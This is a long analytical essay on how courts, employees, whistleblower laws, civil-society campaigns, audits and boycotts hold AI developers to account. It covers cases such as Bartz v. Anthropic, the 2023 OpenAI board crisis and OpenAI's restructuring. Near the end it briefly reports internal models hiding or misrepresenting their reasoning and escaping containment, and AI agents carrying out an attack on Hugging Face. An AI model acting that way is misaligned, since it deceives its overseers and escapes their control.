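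A class action for damages also deals with the free-riding and hesitation that weaken a boycott. Everyone who fits the judge's definition of the class is a member unless they opt out, and the lawyers take the risk of going first because they hope for a share of the money. Rights holders for only 1,802 of the *Bartz* books validly opted out on time.

The larger the class, the more the company stands to lose. US copyright law usually sets damages of at least $750 a work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. One author could have cost Anthropic a trivial sum at worst, but damages for the whole list of works could have ranged from $362 million to $72 billion. Anthropic settled while it was asking an appeals court to undo the class.

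However, the class covered only books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. This excluded many authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded, in some cases because their publishers had failed to register the copyright. They kept the right to sue, but each would have to sue separately or find another group to join.

Mobley's case is a collective action, the form US law prescribes for age discrimination claims. People join only if they sign up. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the judge decides twice whether the members are alike enough to share a case. The first test is easy to pass and lets the plaintiffs notify other applicants. The judge applies a stricter test after the two sides have exchanged evidence, when the defendant can try to break up the group.

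In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley and four other applicants over forty pass the first test. Workday had objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, and that the applicants had different qualifications. The judge found that the applicants shared the same alleged injury, losing the chance to compete "on equal footing with other candidates" (quoted in Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period, so the group could in theory be enormous. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join (Wiggins Childs, *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software*, 2026).

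Metcalf and colleagues expected people in Mobley's position to have to prove intentional discrimination. Mobley has avoided that so far by claiming disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than others without a good enough reason, whatever its designers intended. In opposing the claim, Workday cited two federal appeals courts that have denied job applicants this kind of claim under the age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. Mobley's judge disagreed, and in July 2026 refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, but a higher court could still side with the company later.

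His lawsuit has continued despite a change in federal policy. Three weeks before the May 2025 ruling, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Such an order binds regulators but not private plaintiffs.

### What the companies paid and what they changed

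In the first important ruling in *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train models on books they have bought legally but may not use pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). This favoured Anthropic on the larger question but left the piracy claim, which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement was nearly four times the $390 million that the European Commission could have fined OpenAI, based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Anthropic could afford it because it had raised $13 billion from investors, which it announced in the same week that the settlement figure became public.

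Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated copies. Some authors also wanted the court to order the company to delete its models, credit its sources or set up a licensing scheme, but the judge ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic says it trained none of its commercial models on the pirated collections, and it had begun buying and scanning printed books before the authors sued. The lawsuit therefore brought a heavy penalty for past conduct but changed little about how the company already worked.

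The suits over young people's deaths ask for less money but have probably had more effect on the products. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Developers argue that restricting a chatbot would violate free speech. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed without deciding whether a chatbot's output counts as speech (Bloomberg Government, *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*). Six months later, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in New York, Colorado and Texas (Axios, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). They have not disclosed the sums.

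The ban on open-ended conversations was a large change for a company with a young audience. The lawsuit probably wasn't the only reason for it, because by then a federal regulator was asking questions and senators had proposed a similar ban. But Garcia's case had drawn public attention to the matter, and the judge's ruling meant Character.AI faced disclosure and a trial.

OpenAI has made changes without losing or settling the main cases. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued it for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the same day OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. The company introduced parental controls a month later, and in August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger safeguards.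 *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the company describing its protections for young users as "industry-leading".

The families disagree, and more of them have sued. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents several of them, argues that the safeguards are still inadequate. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on similar grounds in October. By December 1 the San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

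These cases have gone better than *Taking Algorithms to Courts* would suggest, but a death, a pirated book and a lost job are all injuries that courts recognised long before AI. Metcalf and colleagues were more concerned with harms that courts have not long recognised, such as demeaning treatment of a group or a decision nobody can explain. The recent lawsuits give little reason to think that those harms have become easier to sue over.

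### How a developer can avoid a verdict

A developer's terms of use may require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid them to join a class action. A Texas mother told a Senate hearing in 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration because her son had supposedly accepted its terms at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100. Arbitration can be quick and cheap, but it is usually private, so other families don't learn what happened, and the result binds only the parties. The ban on class actions also stops customers from combining claims that are too small to be worth bringing alone.

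Such clauses have limits. The *Bartz* authors did not enter into any agreement with Anthropic when their books were pirated. ChatGPT users accused Microsoft of harming competition through its cloud contract with OpenAI. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to move their claims into arbitration, though the judge still dismissed their antitrust claim.

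A developer can also benefit from delay. The San Francisco court agreed to coordinate the first twelve ChatGPT cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By July there were about two dozen, and Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. Many of the cases concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. A verdict could still compensate the families, but an order to fix that model would come too late to protect anyone.

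Coordination saves the families from arguing the same points twelve or thirty times, and one judge will interpret the law for all of them. But OpenAI won't get one ruling that applies everywhere. A federal judge has allowed a case over a murder and suicide to proceed alongside a similar one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count nine states whose courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel. If those courts disagree, developers may not know what the law requires of them until an appeals court decides.

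Plaintiffs can still wait for payment after they win. The authors settled with Anthropic in August 2025, and the judge gave final approval in July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports several appeals since then, most of them from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. One came from a class member who objected to the settlement itself, and it could hold up everyone's payment. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027.

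A settlement also prevents a higher court from ruling on the case. Garcia's case might have established whether a chatbot's words are protected speech, and *Bartz* might have produced a decision on training with copyrighted books that bound or at least influenced the country's other courts. According to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*, the deal avoided a precedent the rest of the industry was dreading. It would be wrong to blame the plaintiffs for settling. They could have lost at trial, and a grieving parent has no duty to spend five more years in court to clarify the law for others. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out of *Bartz* are suing Anthropic separately, so an appeals court may still rule on the issue.

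A settlement can influence other companies even when it sets no precedent, provided they know the amount. Because *Bartz* was a class action, a judge had to approve the terms in public, and she used that power to cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they requested to about $101.5 million. Any developer can now see that Anthropic paid about $3,000 for each book on the list. That is perhaps a hundred times the price of a new hardback, so the next company has a strong reason to buy the books even though no court ordered it to. Character.AI's competitors don't know what it paid the families, so they can't compare that amount with the cost of protecting teenagers.

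## When employees can force a developer to change course

In November 2023, OpenAI's employees needed five days to reverse their board's decision to dismiss the chief executive. The writers who sued Anthropic over pirated books waited almost two years for a judge to approve their settlement. Employees can move faster because they only have to convince the people in charge that they will stop working, and don't have to prove their case to anybody.

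Employees are an unusual forum. They fail the first of the five conditions, independence, because the developer pays them, and they also have no recognised right to judge its models. But they know more about the developer's conduct than almost any outsider, and losing them would hurt the developer in a way it cannot veto.

### Scarce skills and inside knowledge

AI companies compete for a small number of researchers and engineers. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) attributes these workers' bargaining power to that shortage, following earlier work by Haydn Belfield. If one of them resigns, the company loses know-how and a competitor may gain it.

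*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) points out a weakness in this position. Software keeps running when its engineers stop work, whereas a delivery service stops when its drivers do. The damage comes later, as rivals improve their products and good candidates go elsewhere. An AI developer would probably be hurt sooner than most software companies, since a competitor may release a better model within months.

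Some employees also have more leverage than others. Boag and colleagues borrow an example from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who studied a union drive at a Smithfield pork factory. The workers who unloaded the pigs could stop the whole production line by themselves, and the waiting trucks would block the motorway outside. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer may be the team that keeps a large training run going.

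Staff can also learn about a failed safety test or a rushed release long before a regulator does. The European Commission can demand almost any document it needs, but an employee can tell it which one to ask for. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that without effective government oversight, staff are "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", The Hill reported.

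### From a private worry to a joint demand

An employee who thinks a model is dangerous first has to find out whether colleagues agree. Then somebody has to draft a demand, enough people have to sign it, and management has to believe the signers will act if it refuses.

Secrecy agreements make it risky for employees to discuss the problem widely or ask outsiders for advice. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter, six of them anonymously, and complained that they could raise their concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring them.

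Money discourages people from signing, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested ones. OpenAI also put vested shares at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law would have given him little help.

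Foreign staff may have more to lose. Someone in the United States on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

Employees may also fear being the only one to sign. Suppose ten people have signed a letter, and an engineer considering it would lose $2 million in unvested shares if she were dismissed. If she thinks each signer has a one in four chance of dismissal, signing costs her $500,000 on average. If 700 of her 770 colleagues have signed, the company can't dismiss them all and still function, so signing costs her almost nothing, even though her opinion of the AI model is the same. Early signers face the same difficulty as the first buyer in the boycott model.

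Organisers can reduce the fear of signing by keeping names private until enough people have signed, or by letting people sign anonymously once somebody has checked that they work there. McAlevey also recommends "structure tests", small actions such as wearing the same colour on the same day, which show organisers which teams would join a larger action.

Few campaigns get as far as a credible threat to stop work. Boag and colleagues sorted 150 ethics-related actions by technology workers up to 2021 and found that 73 were letters or petitions. Only 11 were protest strikes, and none was a strike by a majority of staff. In 2017 and 2018, some campaigns won with the support of 1 to 3 percent of the workforce, but companies have since learned to tolerate some bad press and wait out the campaigns. The study used an archive built mainly from English-language news reports, so it may have missed campaigns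 that succeeded quietly inside a company.

### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, Google took on a $9 million contract for Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme to analyse drone footage with AI. Many people saw it as a trial for JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. When employees learned of Maven, about 4,000 signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. The signatories were just under 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company.

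In April 2018, executives debated the contract with some of the employees who had written the petition. The rest of the staff watched, but the debate did not calm them. About a dozen people resigned. Nine influential engineers also refused to build an "air gap", which would physically separate government data from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for secure government work. According to Boag and colleagues, Google could easily have found other engineers to build it but did not want to alienate these nine.

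In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract the following year. A week later it published a set of AI Principles, including a promise not to develop AI for weapons. In October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the certifications JEDI required.

McAlevey's rule is that costly concessions take a lot of power to win, and the Maven contract itself was worth less than an hour of Google's revenue. The employees' success was also limited, because the Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir. The promise on weapons was only a company policy, and Google dropped it in February 2025 along with a similar promise on surveillance. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national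 security.

The petition gave employees no right to block the change, though a union contract might have. Workers at Glitch, a small software company, signed the first collective agreement for software engineers in 2021, but no leading AI developer appears to have signed one that covers what it may build.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI. Its duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. Investors had no vote on the board, and even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat. The board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval, and four of its six members did so on Friday, November 17.

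The board announced that Sam Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. It also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair, and he resigned the same day. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The talks failed on Sunday night, when the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

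On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman and Greg Brockman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. More than 500 had signed by morning and more than 700 by evening. The most widely reported count was 738 out of about 770, or 96 percent. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed. He had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said he regretted it. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Only one of the directors who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, kept a seat.

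The board had full legal authority and used its most serious sanction, but it lost because almost nobody acted on its judgment. The employees wrote that they had asked many times for specific facts and received no written evidence. They couldn't tell whether Altman had done something serious, so the verdict gave them no reason to support the board. Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave examples six months later, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but by then it was too late to change the outcome.

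Microsoft had also assured the staff that it had jobs for all of them, which made leaving much less risky. As the number of signatures grew, employees no longer had to fear being alone in signing. By Monday afternoon, an employee probably risked more by not signing than by signing.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. We can't tell from the number of signatures how many people signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many wanted to protect their shares and how many gave in to pressure from colleagues.

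The board could legally have refused to reinstate Altman. But it would have controlled a company with about 30 employees, while the rest of the staff did the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no say. In March 2024 a law firm hired by the board reported that the previous directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

OpenAI's staff used their power to remove a check on the developer, defending the chief executive against the board that was supposed to hold him to account. Google's staff, by contrast, had opposed a decision by management.

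### Letters, unions and dismissals since 2024

Reis cites some evidence that workers have recently resisted less as AI companies take on more military work. Protest has also become riskier. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A year later, the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 staff at Google DeepMind in London were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its promise on weapons. They were a minority of the company's British staff, but a union can keep up pressure longer than a petition.

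In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models without limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take its place. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a joint letter in which staff at the two rivals wrote that the government was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, which could work only if "none of us know where the others stand". Their reasoning was sound, because a refusal at one company achieves little if its competitor takes the contract. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon anyway. After criticism from inside and outside the company, it amended the text within days to spell out limits on domestic surveillance.

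*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest letter so far, appeared in July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, several Anthropic co-founders and vice presidents at Meta and Google. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and later started another AI company, Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

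OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore hardly a demand on the employers. The signatories asked Washington to act and did not threaten to do anything if their own companies carried on. Of the 1,134 signatories listed on July 28, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter criticising their employers would presumably attract fewer names, since almost a quarter of the signatories stayed anonymous even on one their employers liked.

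Jacob Coxon, acting alone, got more attention in Congress. He resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Three senators with very different views on AI then backed the same bill, as The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports. New York's city council also invited him to a hearing on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). His influence on legislators came from having worked inside Anthropic. The company could manage without him, and his skills were no scarcer than those of his former colleagues.

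Three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which showed their colleagues what might happen to people who stayed. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said that all three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

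In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny acting outside their jobs and warn that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. But the dismissals could discourage others even if justified, because nobody else at the company knows exactly which conduct led to them. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end outside evaluation. OpenAI has not done so, and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors.

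### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (November 24, 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

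OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. Neither has announced that it will stop training or withhold a particular model because of these concerns.

The earlier cases would lead us to expect this. The employees spoke to a reporter anonymously and one by one, so they made no joint demand that management had to answer. Nobody, including the employees themselves, knows how many of them there are. "Many" could mean fifty people or half the staff. A verified anonymous poll, with the result published inside both companies, would settle this with very little effort or risk for each participant.

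Some insiders favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it would also prevent customers and independent researchers from examining those models. Staff would then be almost the only people able to notice a problem, so it would matter even more whether they could report it safely.

### What whistleblowers may report

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. Sayidali and colleagues explain that these laws were little use to the signatories of the 2024 letter, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 partly fills the gap. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025, would go further.

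| | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law involving AI, a poor response to a serious danger to the public, or weak security that could let someone steal the technology |
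| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate | Federal regulators and law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company with the power to investigate |
| What they can do about retaliation | Sue for a court order and recover legal costs | Complain to the Department of Labor, then sue for reinstatement and double back pay |

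The California law is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who works on a model's speed and sees a falsified safety test is probably outside its special protection, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct. The largest developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them monthly on what the company has done in response.

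It is hard to prove why a company dismissed someone, and SB 53 does help with this. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company says she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider cannot settle such a dispute. Under SB 53, an employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, to a high standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

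Neither law would protect someone who goes to the press or to an outside evaluator such as METR, and Coxon's posts would not have qualified. There are good reasons for this, since a public disclosure could reveal a dangerous method or a trade secret. But colleagues who share the concern may never hear about a private report. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports with the names removed, so employees should at least learn that others have come forward.

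### Whose interests the staff serve

Many employees own part of the company they are judging. If an engineer has $3 million in shares and a delayed release would reduce the company's value by 10 percent, the delay costs her $300,000. Anthropic has now gone public, so its staff can see every day how caution affects the value of their shares. Once they are free to sell, though, some will have less reason to stay quiet. Individuals may accept the loss, as Kokotajlo was willing to, but owning shares makes a whole workforce less likely to demand something that would hurt the company's value.

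Employees are also unelected and speak only for themselves. AI researchers are mostly well paid and live in a few cities, while the people who label data or moderate content for AI companies, often in poorer countries, rarely have a say in these campaigns. Plenty of Americans would have wanted Google to help the Pentagon, and an elected government had asked for its help. This is a strong objection to letting staff decide what a developer may build, but a much weaker one to letting them raise an alarm or delay a release until a regulator has looked at it.

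Resignations make the staff even less representative. The most worried employees are the most likely to leave, as Coxon did, so each resignation in protest leaves a workforce slightly more comfortable with the company's plans.

Employees may also lose much of their power as AI takes over their work. *Pacing the Frontier* raises concerns about AI that automates AI research, which is the work many of its signatories do. If OpenAI had needed only 100 people in 2023, with AI agents doing the rest of the work, a mass resignation would have been much less frightening, because the board would have had to keep or replace 100 people instead of 770. Those 100 might have been harder to replace individually, and they could have organized more easily. But the company could also have afforded to pay each of them far more to stay, and there would have been fewer witnesses if something went wrong. Employees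 who want a binding promise on weapons, or a guaranteed right to talk to outside evaluators, are therefore more likely to get it now than in a few years.

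## How civil society, customers and investors apply pressure

OpenAI's employees could threaten to walk out, but a charity or a group of customers has no labour to withdraw and usually knows much less about what happens inside the company. Such groups can still get results without legal authority. They can bring evidence to an official who has that authority, as an audit office does when it reports to parliament, or persuade a developer's customers, investors, insurers or suppliers to make a practice more expensive.

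### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that a new for-profit company would take over its business. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would keep a minority stake and run charitable projects in health care, education and science, but would no longer decide how the company built or released AI.

Members of the public could not easily challenge OpenAI's recapitalization in court, because US law mostly relies on state attorneys general to enforce a charity's duties. The relevant ones were Rob Bonta in California, where OpenAI operates, and Kathy Jennings in Delaware, where it is registered. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that Jennings represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

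On April 9, 2025, about 60 foundations, unions and civic groups filed a formal petition with California Attorney General Rob Bonta, which obliged his office to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the groups asked him to investigate and to sue for a court order halting OpenAI's restructuring, protecting the full value of the nonprofit's assets and moving them to a separate nonprofit with an independent board. California had set a precedent in the 1990s, when it made nonprofit health insurers that were becoming for-profit companies put the value of their charitable assets into independent foundations. Former OpenAI employees also petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware in April 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports.

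On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Sam Altman told employees that the company made the decision after "hearing from civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general, according to Fortune (2025). Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

Both officials were already looking into OpenAI before the petition. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, and Bonta's office sent OpenAI questions that December, as The Markup (2025) reported. Campaigners may have helped prompt those questions, since Public Citizen had asked Bonta to examine OpenAI's nonprofit status in January 2024. The petition probably did more to shape the result than to start the investigation. It made a list of demands public, so anyone could compare them with what Bonta eventually accepted.

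### What the officials obtained, and how it has held up

In October 2025, both attorneys general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's revised restructuring plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which a former OpenAI employee wrote with legal and policy advocates, counts 20 concessions. It calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition behind the petition, graded the company a year later in its *OpenAI Report Card*.

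| | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Agreement, October 2025 | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | The nonprofit would be a minority shareholder | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board |
| Safety decisions | Directors could at best balance the mission against profit | Directors may consider only the mission, and a nonprofit committee can halt a release | The committee exists, but campaigners doubt that part-time directors can do the job |
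| The nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion | Campaigners still want an independent valuation |
| Supervision by the attorneys general | Almost none over the company | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of major changes | California has sued OpenAI under other laws |

The power to halt a release is the most valuable of these gains, because California's SB 53 gives no official that power. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. OpenAI can't end the agreement without Attorney General Bonta's consent.

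The petitioners did not get the independent board they wanted. The agreement required just one more director who serves only the nonprofit, to be appointed within a year. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that this met the requirement. It also says the agreement obliges OpenAI to give the safety committee enough staff, but the agreement contains no such term. The officials had left staffing to OpenAI, which is why Not For Private Gain had listed it among the things to watch.

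When campaigners rely on an official's authority, that official also has interests of his own. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state alongside its safety concessions. That promise protects jobs and tax revenue, and nobody in the coalition had petitioned for it.

The agreement gave Bonta's office the right to quarterly meetings with senior executives and to timely information about the company's operations. After the attack on Hugging Face, Bonta still had to use subpoenas, and on November 16, 2026 he sued. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of answering the subpoenas with little more than public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. According to the California Attorney General's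 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are right, the scheduled meetings did not give Bonta what he needed. He sued under unfair competition and nuisance law, which applies to every company in the state, so he could have brought the case without the 2025 agreement.

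In May, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had gone back to Bonta and asked him to revisit the deal and order an independent valuation, citing evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman (EyesOnOpenAI, 2026). Two of its members, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), then turned to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, they urged the SEC to pause or set conditions on OpenAI's planned flotation until the company disclosed the risks of its unusual structure. They also warned investors that a court might order OpenAI to give the nonprofit more shares. Delaware had hired an investment bank, Moelis, to analyse the transaction, but Aguilar and Bracy maintain that no independent appraiser confirmed that the nonprofit received fair value.

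### Audits that name companies

Bad publicity may be enough to make a company fix a fault when the fix is cheap. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing gender from photographs, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made very few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women. The researchers published the error rates and named the companies.

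Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

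All three companies in the first audit released better versions, while Amazon in 2018 was almost as inaccurate as IBM had been a year earlier. This is unusually good evidence that naming a company works, because most campaigns have no comparison group. It isn't conclusive, since nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017, and the other three may have concentrated on photographs like those in the test. Improving accuracy also did not settle whether the police should use the software. Amazon kept selling its product to them until June 2020, when it announced a pause during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

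Ordinary users can carry out such audits too. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 cases in which people responded to harm from an algorithm they did not control. Twitter users who suspected racial bias in how the site cropped photographs tested it together in public, and Twitter changed its system. British students protested against exam grades assigned by an algorithm, and teachers' grades replaced them. Uber and Lyft drivers switched off their apps at the same time to create an apparent shortage, which pushed up fares.

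DeVrio and colleagues didn't try to measure how often such tactics succeed, and well-known successes are easier to find than failures. In the one failure they include, families complained that Amazon was recommending products that people had used for suicide. Amazon replied that customer safety was a top concern and kept selling them. Gains can also disappear, as when Elon Musk disbanded Twitter's AI ethics team after he bought the company.

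### What a boycott costs the company

When OpenAI took over the Pentagon work that Anthropic had refused to do without limits, many users announced under the slogan "QuitGPT" that they were leaving ChatGPT. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports measurements from Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. On Saturday, February 28, 2026, Americans removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as on the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775 percent. Claude reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

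The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent on the Saturday and another 5 percent on the Sunday, but were still only 2 percent below the previous week. Worldwide, daily use rose on the Monday. Very few people delete a popular app on a normal day, so even four times as many is a small share of its users. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* calls the boycott "a rounding error in OpenAI's business".

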